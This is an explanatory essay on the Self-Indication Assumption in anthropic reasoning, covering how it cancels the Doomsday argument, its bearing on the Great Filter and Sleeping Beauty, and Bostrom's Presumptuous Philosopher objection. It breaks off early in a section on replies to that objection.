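# The Self-Indication Assumption and the Presumptuous Philosopher Objection

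## The Self-Indication Assumption and how it cancels the Doomsday argument

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is a rule of probability for reasoning from the fact that one exists. Under it, a hypothesis gains credence in proportion to the number of observers that would exist if it were true, where an observer is any being who could be doing the reasoning. The rule belongs to anthropic reasoning, the study of evidence that you can have only because you exist. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the rule, rejects it, and the cosmologist Ken Olum defends it. It was first used to answer the Doomsday argument, the argument that humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Its best-known difficulty is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, in which a user of the rule claims to settle a question of cosmology without an experiment.

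The probabilities here are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Your prior for a hypothesis is your credence in it before you take some piece of evidence into account. To update on the evidence using Bayes' rule, you multiply each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a friend has a fair coin and a two-headed coin, picks one blindly and tosses heads. The products are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the fair coin, so your credence that your friend picked the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

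### One observer or two

Suppose a fair coin lands out of sight. If it lands heads, one observer comes into existence, in Room 1. If it lands tails, two observers come into existence, in Rooms 1 and 2, and neither can see the other. You are an observer in this set-up and know how it works, but you have not yet looked at the number on your door. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

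The main rival of SIA is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you leave the probabilities of heads and tails at 1/2 each and then reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who actually exist. The probability that you are the one observer on heads is 1/2, and the probability that you are either given observer on tails is 1/4. Under SIA, you multiply each prior by the number of observers, which gives 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails. After rescaling, the probability of heads is 1/3 and that of tails is 2/3, and each of the three places you might occupy has probability 1/3.

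Now you look at the door and read "Room 1". Under SSA, the probability of being in Room 1 with heads is 1/2 and with tails is 1/4, so the probability of heads rises to 2/3. Under SIA, both are 1/3, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2. SIA therefore departs from 1/2 before you look, while SSA departs from it afterward. The Doomsday argument applies the same SSA reasoning to humanity instead of the rooms.

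The name SIA has two uses. In Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), it means only multiplying each world's probability by its number of observers. This is an addition to SSA, which still spreads credence over the observers within a world. Writers on the forum LessWrong use SIA for the combined rule, which amounts to reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers, each weighted by their probability of existing. From here on, SIA means the combined rule.

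SSA also requires a reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random sample. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives an example in which your credence depends heavily on this choice. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees belong to the reference class, being human was certain on heads but had only a 1 in 100 chance on tails, so your credence in heads should be 99%. If they do not belong, it should stay at 1/2. A user of SSA therefore has to decide whether chimpanzees' minds qualify them for the reference class before assigning a credence to heads, even though he already knows that he is human.

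Under SIA the problem goes away. Count the chimpanzees, and tails starts with a hundredfold advantage, because it has 1,000 observers against ten; finding that you are human then removes exactly that advantage. Leave them out, and both worlds have ten observers, with no advantage to remove. The answer is 1/2 either way. In general, let R be the number of observers in the reference class in some world, and M the number of those whose evidence matches yours. Then:

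SSA weight = prior × M/R

SIA weight = prior × R × M/R = prior × M

R cancels, so the result depends only on M. The reference class can be as wide as you like, as long as it includes everyone whose evidence matches yours.

### The Doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the Doomsday argument, and the physicists J. Richard Gott and Holger Nielsen independently developed versions of it. The argument uses your birth rank, your position in the order of birth among all humans, as evidence. In Olum's example, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and for simplicity humanity has only two possible futures. It either dies out fairly soon, after 200 billion births in total, or lasts long enough for the total to reach 200 trillion.

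Say that after thinking about wars, asteroids and the rest you put 10% on the short future. If you are a random sample from all humans who will ever live, your chance of being the 60 billionth is 1 in 200 billion on the short future and 1 in 200 trillion on the long one. Your actual rank is a thousand times more probable if the end is near. By Bayes' rule the credence in the short future becomes

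0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99.

The probability of early extinction has therefore risen from 10% to 99% without any new facts about wars or asteroids. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* uses the same population figures and goes from 5% to 98%. Even a reader who started at one in a thousand would end at about even odds. The argument assumes SSA with a wide reference class. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* derives it from SSA and the universal reference class, which includes all observers.

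A realistic version of the argument needs more than two possible futures, and its result depends on the prior probabilities assigned to them. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, the physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994) tried priors proportional to N to the power −s, where N is the total population, up to some very large maximum. Learning your birth rank changed the expectation from a long future to a short one only when s was between 1 and 2. With a steeper prior you already expected a short future, and with a flatter one you still expect a huge total. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *Reasoning about doom*. If you start with equal credence in every total up to some enormous number, then after updating on your birth rank, a total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total somewhere between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000. It is not obvious that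 this should worry anyone.

Schwarz does, however, have a cleaner case in which two hypotheses are enough. We have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will secure our survival across the planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure this digit, and equal priors seem right. Yet by the Doomsday reasoning, our low birth rank makes the digit almost certainly even. That conclusion is hard to accept, and worries about the shape of the prior do not make it easier.

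### Why the cancellation is exact

Before considering birth rank, a user of SIA multiplies the weight of the long future by a thousand, because it contains a thousand times as many people as the short one.

| Credence in | Short future (200 billion) | Long future (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 90% |
| After birth rank alone | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| After SIA's weighting alone | 0.011% | 99.989% |
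| After the weighting and then birth rank | 10% | 90% |

Nothing here depends on the figures. Write n(h) for the total number of humans on hypothesis h, r for your birth rank, and ∝ for "is proportional to". Then:

P(h | you exist) ∝ n(h) × P(h)

P(h | you exist with rank r) ∝ 1/n(h) × n(h) × P(h) = P(h)

The number n(h) cancels because it appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor. A larger population has more places you could fill, but each place is a smaller share of the whole. In the terms used above, M is 1 on every hypothesis, because each history that lasts long enough has exactly one 60 billionth human.

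Kopf and colleagues illustrate this with two roads that run north to south, one with few houses and one with many. A house picked at random from both roads together is probably on the road with many houses. But if it turns out to be the fifth house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has one fifth house. Similarly, if you are the 60 billionth human, your birth rank only rules out hypotheses on which fewer humans ever live. The others keep their original relative probabilities.

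Several people share credit for this discovery. Bostrom's *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* credits the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks with being the first to make something like this objection, in 1992, "albeit not very transparently". Bostrom adds in his notes in the *Anthropic Preprint Archive* that Dieks's paper lacked the calculation showing that the cancellation is exact. According to Bostrom's *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, Dieks reasoned that anyone who accepts SSA must also accept SIA, because if the size of humanity made no difference to your chance of being born, your place in its history could not be random.

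Kopf and colleagues gave the first exact proof of the cancellation, for any prior over population sizes. The philosophers Bartha and Hitchcock followed, apparently independently, in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). They accept the Doomsday argument's claim that, given that we exist, our existing now favours an early end. But they argue that our existing at all favours a late one, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel. Their difficulty was that nobody ever learns of their own existence as new information. They treat it as philosophers treat other "old evidence", by asking what your credence would have been if you had not known it. Olum's treatment (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2002) is the clearest, and it adds arguments that SIA is true.

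Those arguments are needed because, as Kopf and colleagues acknowledge, the proof alone does not refute the Doomsday argument. They start from the probability that a history of a given length occurs, whether or not it includes you. An advocate of the Doomsday argument can instead start from the probability of a history that does include you, in which case correcting for birth rank still shifts probability toward shorter histories. Kopf and colleagues think their own starting point is more basic, and claim only that it makes the Doomsday argument unnecessary. Leslie objected that giving extra weight to populous histories makes sense only if we were once immaterial souls hoping for bodies, with better hopes the more bodies there were going to be. Bostrom says that using this weighting against the Doomsday argument begs the question if its only support is that it removes an unwelcome conclusion.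 He also points to cases, including the Presumptuous Philosopher, where people do not know their birth rank, so nothing cancels the boost for populous worlds.

### Dieks's argument without SIA

Dieks later argued instead that the cancellation does not need SIA. *The Probability of Doom* (Dieks 2001) described the Doomsday argument as "formally valid, but ineffective". The argument goes from a prior to a posterior without establishing what either number should be. *Reasoning About the Future* (Dieks 2005), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Synthese* in 2007, applies this point to the forecasts that people actually make.

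A figure like 10% comes from studying the hazards and estimating how probable a catastrophe is over the coming centuries. We can use the result as a prediction only because we know that we live now, a certain time before the events in question. The figure therefore already reflects our place in history, so treating it as a prior and then updating on the date uses the date twice.

On this account, the real prior is what you would believe if you forgot the date. You might then be anywhere in the 200 billion lives of the short history or the 200 trillion of the long one, and your credence in the short history should fall drastically. You can calculate the new credence by running Bayes' rule backwards. Someone who knows the date gives the short history odds of 1 to 9. Dividing those odds by the factor of a thousand that birth rank contributes gives 1 to 9,000, or a probability of 0.011%. Learning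 the date again brings the probability back to 10%.

That 0.011% matches the figure in the SIA row of the table, which is why Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter of SIA" who would vigorously deny it. But Dieks and Olum reason differently. Olum treats 10% as a prior about the world, and your existence and your rank as two pieces of evidence that happen to cancel out. For Dieks, 10% is the final result and existence is never evidence, so he needs no principle about possible people. He does need the estimate to have been made with the date already known. That is plausible for the risk of an asteroid strike in the next century, but less clear for Schwarz's device, where the even odds come from ignorance about a digit and have no obvious connection with when we live. A user of SIA can answer that the digit is as likely to be odd as even, while Dieks would have to show that the even odds already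 take the date into account.

Dieks extends the analysis to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. The puzzle has the same structure as the case where a coin toss decides whether there are one or two observers, with awakenings in place of observers. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should assign heads a probability of 1/3, then return to the prior probability of 1/2 when she learns that this is her first awakening. "Halfers" hold that she should start at 1/2 and move to 2/3. Dieks concludes that thirders should find the Doomsday argument ineffective and that halfers should accept that doom is imminent, and he thinks the halfers are wrong.

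*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view other than SIA must accept the Doomsday argument. That thesis is too strong if Dieks is right that SIA is dispensable here. But if Bostrom is right that Dieks holds SIA under another description, Dieks's position does not conflict with the paper.

### Many civilisations

SSA can also undo the Doomsday shift without SIA, given certain facts about the rest of the universe. Bostrom supposes that you know of a million small civilisations, with 200 billion members each over their whole history, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of these civilisations, and based on ordinary evidence you assign a 10% probability to its being small.

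Almost everyone lives in a large civilisation. A random observer is a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is large, so learning that you are human lowers your credence in "small" from 10% to 0.011%. You then learn that you are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is large, so your credence in "small" returns to 10%. The arithmetic is the same as under SIA, but you have not weighted the hypotheses by population, because the universe contains the same number of observers either way. The original argument went wrong by leaving the other civilisations out of the reference class.

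This holds only if you know what proportion of civilisations die young. If you only suspect that other civilisations exist and have no idea how many die young, our early position becomes a reason to think that more of them do, and that we probably will too. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, reach a matching result for a universe with infinitely many civilisations, where the Doomsday argument applies only to influences that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. It would raise your estimate of the risk from a danger that every technological species faces, but not the risk from a stray asteroid.

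SIA also protects against that general pessimism, provided that the number of species reaching our stage is the same on every hypothesis. Those species supply the observers whose evidence matches ours, and how long the species last afterwards does not change how many of those observers there are. If the hypotheses differ in that number of species, SIA gives its own reason to expect doom.

### The Great Filter

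The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever keeps dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads visibly through space the Great Filter. We see no such civilisation, so at least one step on the way must be very hard. That step may be behind us, such as the origin of life, or ahead of us, in which case nearly every species like ours fails before it reaches that stage.

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that SIA implies the Great Filter is probably ahead of us. Take two universes with equal priors, each with a million suitable planets and a single species that ends up colonising space. In the early-filter universe, only that species reaches our stage. In the late-filter universe, all million reach it and all but one then fail. The sky looks about equally empty in both. But the late-filter universe has a million times as many observers in our position, so under SIA it is a million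 times more likely. Our chance of colonising space is then about two in a million. There is about a one in a million chance that we are in the early-filter universe, where success is certain, and about the same chance that we are the one species that succeeds in the late-filter universe.

Grace's *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why birth rank does not cancel this boost, although it cancels the other one. In the ordinary Doomsday argument, the hypotheses differ in how many people there are unlike you, with later birth ranks. SSA then favours the smaller world by exactly as much as the weighting by population favours the larger. In the filter case, the hypotheses differ in how many people there are like you. Every species that gets as far as ours has its own 60 billionth member, so knowing your rank does not rule out the extra people you might be. M, which was 1 throughout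 the cancellation proof, is now far larger on one hypothesis than on the other. SSA can also favour the world with more people in your position, and when it does, SIA adds to the shift.

Rejecting SIA does little to avoid the conclusion that human extinction is a greater risk than one would otherwise think. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, ran the filter model under three principles and reached that conclusion under each, though under SSA the result varied with some of the model's parameters. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Katja Grace* lists the principles as SIA, SSA and Full Non-indexical Conditioning, which conditions on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. Hanson accepted the argument in a post titled *Very Bad News*. The post *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised an objection, which its author later withdrew.

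Grace's argument is still less secure than the cancellation proof, which holds for any prior, because its conclusion depends on which universes one compares. SIA raises the probability of any universe with many species at our stage, including one where life began late everywhere and no filter exists. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* grants that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject a very large early filter. But it argues that if even a few civilisations survive and run enormous numbers of simulations of people at our stage, most observers with our evidence are simulated. SIA then favours universes in which some civilisations survive, along with the hypothesis that we are simulated in one of them.

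## The case for SIA, from Olum to LessWrong

SIA cancels the Doomsday argument, but that is not in itself a reason to think SIA is true. Olum argues for it from the premise that you should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. Suppose God creates ten people in one set of numbered rooms and a thousand in another. You wake up in one of the rooms and cannot yet see its number. Nearly everyone is in the large set, so your credence that you are too should be 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. Then you find that your number is between 1 and 10. Each set has ten people with such numbers, so your credence should fall to 1/2. Olum, Bostrom and Leslie agree on all of this.

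In the God's Coin Toss thought experiment, God flips a fair coin and creates only one of the two sets, ten people on heads or a thousand on tails. Under SIA the answers stay the same. Your credence in tails is 0.99 before you see your number and 1/2 after you find that your number is in the first ten. Under SSA your credence in tails starts at 1/2. It drops to about 0.01 when you see the low number, because a low number was certain on heads and had a 1 in 100 chance on tails.

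### A random draw or a guaranteed place

Olum looks for the point where the two sides disagree by replacing God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. She tosses a coin and fills ten numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. In one version, she draws all the subjects at random from the pool. In the other, she has promised you a place whatever the coin shows, and she draws only the other subjects at random.

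| Credence in tails | Before you see your room number | After you find it is in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.99 | 1/2 |
| Guaranteed place | 1/2 | 0.01 |

In the random draw, you were a hundred times more likely to end up in a numbered room if the coin landed tails. With a guaranteed place, you knew from the start that you would take part, so finding yourself in a room is no evidence about how the coin landed. Both rows are ordinary probability, and the dispute is over whether existing is more like being picked in the random draw or having a guaranteed place.

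Olum's main argument for the random draw is that the guarantee cannot hold for everyone. On tails, a thousand people sit in rooms, and under SSA each of them reasons as if she would also have been there on heads, although heads has only ten places. For the guarantee to apply to you, God would have had to create you however the coin fell, while creating most of your neighbours only because it landed tails. The fact that you exist, and so must be among those chosen, does not support the guarantee, because a subject in the random draw can also see that she is in a numbered room, and she should still favour tails.

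A defender of SSA can reply that this confuses two conditionals. "Had the coin landed heads, I would have been one of the ten" is false for most of the thousand, but SSA needs only "If the coin did land heads, then I am one of the ten." That is true for all of them, because each knows that she exists, so the thousand people do not contradict one another. But a subject in the random draw can truthfully make the same claim, and it gives her no reason to keep her credence in heads at 1/2. The defender therefore needs some other reason to treat existing differently from being picked.

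Bostrom suggests a difference: a volunteer whom the experimenter passes over is still in her waiting room and can find out that she lost, but you could never have found out that you do not exist. He imagines a messenger who picks someone at random from all possible observers, checks whether that observer exists, and reports back. SIA would be the right way to treat this news, because the messenger might have reported that the observer does not exist. Bostrom concludes that you are a sample from the actual observers only, and that your existence counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it unlikely that there would be any observers in your reference class.

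Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written widely on anthropics for LessWrong, challenges this reply. In a simplified version of his argument, God creates a hundred people in the dark and tosses a fair coin. He kills 99 of them on heads and one on tails, then rings a bell. If you hear it, your credence in tails should be 0.99, since your chance of surviving was 1 in 100 on heads and 99 in 100 on tails. Your survival is evidence even though you could not have heard the bell if you had died. Armstrong then moves the killing earlier and earlier, until God simply creates one person on heads and 99 on tails. Under SIA, your credence in tails is 0.99 throughout. Under SSA, it is 0.99 as long as the victims exist at some point, but falls to 1/2 once they are never created.

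Bostrom can defend drawing the line there, because people who lived for a second were actual observers and people whom God never created were not. But then the difference between even odds and odds of 99 to 1 depends entirely on whether people who are gone before you start reasoning were ever alive for a moment.

### Jumps, chimpanzees and quantum coins

Olum also collects cases in which SSA makes your credence depend on things that seem irrelevant. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and a smaller number, N, on heads, and you know N. Under SIA, your credence in heads is N/(N + 10 billion), which shrinks smoothly to zero as N does. Under SSA, it stays at 1/2 for every N down to one, then drops to zero when N is zero. But on Bostrom's view, what matters is whether anyone exists, so your credence should jump between N = 1 and N = 0. The case is therefore less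 damaging to SSA than it looks, since it mostly restates the disagreement.

The chimpanzee example, in which SSA's answer depends on whether chimpanzees belong in the reference class, is stronger. Suppose God creates both groups, one of ten humans and one of ten humans and 990 chimpanzees, instead of tossing a coin to choose between them. Olum points out that a human should then think she is equally likely to be in either group, regardless of chimpanzee psychology. Chimpanzee psychology matters only when a coin decides which group exists, and only if you treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

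A quantum coin produces a similar contrast. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes happen in separate branches, so both sets of rooms exist, and even a user of SSA should have a credence of 1/2 in heads after seeing a low number. If only one outcome happens, her credence should be 0.99. Her estimate of humanity's risk of extinction therefore depends on how she interprets quantum mechanics. Olum also complains that under SSA the estimate can depend on aliens in regions that can never affect us. Bostrom answers that these are credences, not physical chances, and that beliefs about distant things can reasonably bear on beliefs about near ones even when the things themselves don't affect each other. This reply deals with the aliens but is less reassuring about the coin, because two people who agree on every experimental prediction would still disagree about how likely we are to survive.

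### Does rejecting SIA lead to Doomsday?

The philosopher Matthew Adelstein goes further than Olum in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*, 2024). He tries to show that Doomsday reasoning is absurd, then argues that only SIA avoids it.

One of its cases is Bostrom's Lazy Adam. Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so the couple firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose that a wounded deer limps past on one morning in a thousand, and that having a child would bring the total number of humans to two billion. Adam is certain to be among the first two humans if the deer comes, but has a one in a billion chance of being among them if it does not. With all humans in the reference class, SSA therefore moves the odds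 from 999 to 1 against the deer to about a million to one in favour. Under SIA, the usual cancellation leaves the odds unchanged. Bostrom accepts that Adam should expect the deer, but denies that the plan would cause it to come.

Adelstein's own case replaces the deer with a poker game. A machine will keep humanity alive for an enormous number of years unless the next 100 hands are all royal flushes, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^581. But if the long future contains more than roughly 10^592 people, our birth rank is strong enough evidence against that future to outweigh those odds, and someone who reasons as Adam did should expect the royal flushes.

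To show that this follows from rejecting SIA, Adelstein imagines an Adam who does not know that he is the first human. He gives equal credence to two hypotheses: that the first human never has descendants, and that the human total reaches ten billion. Since he rejects SIA, he does not favour the larger population. Then he learns that he is the first human. The probability of this was 1 if only one human ever exists, and one in ten billion if ten billion do, so by Bayes' rule he should be almost sure that he will die childless. Only favouring the larger population beforehand, as SIA does, could have offset this update.

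In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom blocks the argument by letting the reference class change with what you know. Before the voice speaks, Adam's class contains everyone who does not know their rank. Afterwards it contains only people who know that they are first, which means Adam alone on either hypothesis. His evidence is then equally probable on both, so his credence stays at 1/2.

Adelstein objects that Adam's credence can now move in only one direction. If he learns that he is not the first human, he becomes certain of the large population, and if he learns that he is the first, his credence stays the same. On average, then, he should expect to become more confident in the large population, which means he should be more confident already. Bostrom replies that when the voice speaks, Adam not only learns his rank but also stops being someone who is ignorant of it, so the usual rule for updating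 does not straightforwardly apply.

A variant of the coin toss shows the problem with that answer. God creates a million people whichever way the coin lands. On heads they all wear red jackets, while on tails one wears red and the rest wear blue. If you see that yours is red, you should surely be almost certain of heads. But if your reference class contains only people who know that their jackets are red, your credence in heads stays at 1/2. This is a problem for Bostrom because he wants to be able to test theories of a universe so large that somebody somewhere makes almost any observation by accident, which requires comparing the proportions of observers who see one thing or another. So he needs a narrow class for Adam and a wide one for the jackets, and it is hard to think of a rule that would give both without being designed to.

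Others accept this consequence. Jesse Clifton, commenting on Joe Carlsmith's *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), defends SSA with the minimal reference class, which contains only observers with exactly your evidence, and is willing to keep a credence of 1/2 in the red jacket case. Clifton compares the case to drawing a ball from an urn that is equally likely to hold ten balls or a hundred. Drawing a ball is no reason to think the urn probably holds a hundred. That is true of the urn, but you were going to draw a ball either way, so the analogy assumes that you were guaranteed to exist, which Olum disputes.

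According to Adelstein, Milan Ćirković compares Adam to a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. We should expect the time traveller to fail for some mundane reason, and Adam should likewise expect that he will not carry out his plan, or that he will have few descendants even if he does. Adelstein replies with a case that leaves little room for other failures. Humanity faces hardly any threat except a bomb that will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If survival would multiply the total population by a thousand, Doomsday reasoning raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. Ćirković also distinguishes the deer's physical chance of appearing, which Adam's plan doesn't affect, from Adam's credence that it will appear. But the complaint was about the credence. The consequences of the deer's appearance lie in the future, so they have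 left no traces for Adam to observe.

Adelstein's conclusion therefore needs a qualification. Rejecting SIA commits you to the Doomsday argument if you also update in the ordinary way and count later people among those you might have been. You can give up either assumption, but then you have trouble learning from the colour of your jacket.

### Sleeping Beauty

Several prominent writers on LessWrong hold SIA, and many of their arguments use the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Applied to awakenings, SIA gives the thirders' answer, that on waking she should assign heads a probability of one third. Carlsmith, a philosopher whose four-part series is the fullest defence of SIA on the forum, accepts this answer, partly on the basis of an argument by the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius.

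In a variant of the experiment, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands, again without remembering. There are now four possibilities, heads or tails on Monday or Tuesday, and she should give each a probability of 1/4. An hour after she wakes, a bell rings if it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If she hears no bell, she rules out that possibility and gives the remaining three 1/3 each. The original puzzle differs only in that the experimenters let her sleep through Tuesday on heads. Thirders say that this difference cannot matter, since in both versions Beauty knows that she is not in the heads-Tuesday situation. Under SSA with a wide reference class it does matter, and her probability for heads is 1/3 in the bell version but 1/2 in the original. This is Armstrong's contrast between killing people and never creating them, applied to awakenings.

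Adelstein also gives a Sleeping Beauty version of the poker game, in which Beauty will wake infinitely many times unless a game at the end of the first day produces ten royal flushes in a row. If a halfer wakes and learns that it is the first day, she should be certain that the game will produce the flushes.

*Sleeping Beauty as a Mind Killer*, a LessWrong post, makes two objections to relying on the puzzle. The first is that the Monday and Tuesday awakenings on tails are not independent events, because both happen, one after the other. Thirders reply that they are still rival answers to the question of what day it is now. The second objection is that the puzzle assumes only one outcome of the toss is real. If SIA favours the largest possible universe, it favours many worlds, where both outcomes are real, so the puzzle tests SIA under an assumption that SIA makes improbable. That seems a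 fair objection to treating the puzzle as a decisive test, though a thought experiment can stipulate a single world.

*Survey Results Pt. 4* reports how users of the prediction-market site Manifold, a community close to LessWrong, answered the Sleeping Beauty problem. Of those who responded, 47 chose 1/3, 18 chose 1/2, and 19 called the problem ambiguous. Another seven were "double halfers", who keep to 1/2 even after Beauty learns that it is Monday. These figures are at best a rough guide to support for SIA, because someone can answer 1/3 without accepting SIA in general.

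### Life without a reference class

These writers are also drawn to SIA because it doesn't need a reference class. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) again argues that SIA is the better view, and that we should consider accepting its result in Bostrom's cosmology case. The LessWrong post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* presents the rule as just ordinary updating on one's own existence.

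It remains unclear why existence should work like a draw from a pool of possible people. Carlsmith finds this picture less than satisfying and tries another, which Katja Grace suggested. On this view, you are unsure who you are, so you spread your credence over everyone you might be, in proportion to how likely each is to exist. Beauty might be in the heads-Monday, tails-Monday or tails-Tuesday awakening. Each has a 1/2 chance of occurring, so each gets 1/3. But the reasoning can be repeated indefinitely. If tails now has probability 2/3, each tails awakening is twice as likely to occur as the heads one, which lowers heads to 1/5. Another round lowers it to 1/9, and so on toward zero. Carlsmith therefore does not rely heavily on the idea.

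SIA also requires you to count observers. According to Carlsmith, the researcher Paul Christiano objects that such counts fit badly with quantum mechanics and with physical accounts of probability. Christiano gives the example of slicing a computer that is running a mind into two computers running the same mind. It is unclear whether there are now two observers, or what to say if one slice is thicker than the other. Carlsmith admits the problem but expects most rival views to share it, since they also require counting the people in God's rooms.

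### From credences to bets

Olum also argues from betting. If God repeats his coin toss many times, about half the people in rooms 1 to 10 will belong to groups of ten, so anyone there who bets on heads at odds of 99 to 1 will lose money over the long run. Leslie accepts this but says that repeated bets are the wrong guide in such cases, which Olum finds a strange claim about probability.

With Beauty, however, betting does not settle whether halfers or thirders are right. Suppose that every time she wakes she can accept a bet that loses $10 on tails and pays some amount on heads. On tails she loses twice, so judged from Sunday she needs $20 on heads to break even. A halfer who considers each bet by itself will accept $10, and on average she loses $5 per experiment. A thirder asks for $20. So far this favours the thirder, but the argument assumes causal decision theory, in which you count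 only the effects of your current choice. In evidential decision theory you also treat that choice as evidence about what you do in the other awakening.

| Smallest payout on heads that Beauty accepts | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads 1/2 | $10 | $20 |
| Credence in heads 1/3 | $20 | $40 |

A thirder who uses evidential decision theory counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her stakes, so she turns down bets that she would have welcomed on Sunday. In *Anthropics*, Tristan Cook concludes that SIA with causal decision theory and minimal-reference-class SSA with evidential decision theory both lead to the best decisions. Cook prefers evidential theories and therefore ranks that form of SSA above SIA. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that a bettor can also guarantee a loss, through a series of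 bets, for someone who combines minimal-reference-class SSA with evidential decision theory. It suggests that beliefs about one's place in the world may not need to be justified by betting arguments at all.

Armstrong, who once argued for SIA, came to think that the question of credence was the wrong one. His Anthropic Decision Theory asks only what observers should do, given that all those in the same position will choose alike. Take the coin that creates one observer on heads and two on tails, and offer each of them a coupon that costs x dollars and pays $1 on tails. If the observers care about their total winnings, the expected gain is

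½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so they should buy at any price below 2/3. If they care about average winnings, the second observer on tails adds nothing, the expected gain is ½ − x, and they should buy only below 1/2. People who value totals thus act like users of SIA, and people who value averages act like users of SSA, although they need not disagree about any fact.

The result is elegant, but selfish observers are harder to fit into it. Armstrong has them bet at even odds, as under SSA. That again assumes observers are guaranteed a place, so that the person who buys the coupon on tails would also have been there to lose money on heads. Carlsmith's more basic reservation is that people with quite different values can all wonder whether the universe contains many copies of them. That is a question about what the world is like, which a theory of what to buy doesn't answer.

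The LessWrong user Ape in the coat, replying to Carlsmith's post, doubts that there should be a single rule. SSA and SIA each work when their assumptions are true, and which assumptions are true depends on the experiment. Olum's two protocols support this for volunteers in a laboratory, but nobody has observed how possible people become actual. Ape in the coat proposes to update on anthropic evidence only when SSA and SIA agree that we should. This gives the right answer about the red jacket and avoids extreme conclusions elsewhere. In God's Coin Toss, however, your credence in tails stays at 1/2 when you learn that your room number is low, while a high number would make you certain of tails. Your credence in tails could therefore rise but never fall, like ignorant Adam's credence in a large population under Bostrom's changing reference class.

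Carlsmith is open to a third theory but pessimistic that one will avoid the problems of both rules. Anyone who answers 1/3 when tails means two awakenings seems committed to being almost certain of tails when it means a trillion, because the same argument applies to any number of awakenings.

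## The Presumptuous Philosopher and the replies to it

Someone who becomes almost certain of tails because it means a trillion awakenings should reason the same way about theories of the universe, and Bostrom based the best-known objection to SIA on this. In his thought experiment, set in 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. The universe is finite on both, but it contains 10^24 observers on T1 and 10^36 on T2. The physics favours neither theory, and a simple experiment will soon refute one of them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother with the experiment, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and so, under SIA, is a trillion times more likely to be true.

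Birth rank canceled the boost in the Doomsday argument, but it cannot do so here because you do not know your rank among all observers in the cosmos. You may know that you are roughly the 60 billionth human, but not how many observers on other planets came before you. If the extra observers in T2 belong to other species, your rank among humans leaves the boost in place, as in the Great Filter case. If you learned that you were the 10^20th observer in the history of the cosmos, the odds would return to even, because each theory would contain exactly one such observer.

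Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the Doomsday argument works even for people who don't know their birth rank. That would help SIA, because Bostrom's objection depends on cases where SIA applies and the Doomsday argument does not. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom by arguing that Monton's version fails.

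The objection then runs:

1. If SIA is correct, you should favour T2 by a trillion to one before anyone runs the experiment.
2. It is unreasonable to be that confident about cosmology just because you exist.
3. So SIA is incorrect.

Bostrom sees no relevant difference between this case and a coin toss that decides how many observers to create, so he rejects SIA there too. He also considers a wheel of fortune with a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a million observers instead of one. Under SIA, an observer who knows only this should be about 99.9% sure that the unlikely result came up, although her evidence fits the likely result equally well.

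### A penalty for large universes

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the two theories start out about equally likely. If one agreed theory implied that many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others, we should expect to be in a large one. Olum treats possible observers like actual ones, so he gives the same answer when only one of the universes exists.

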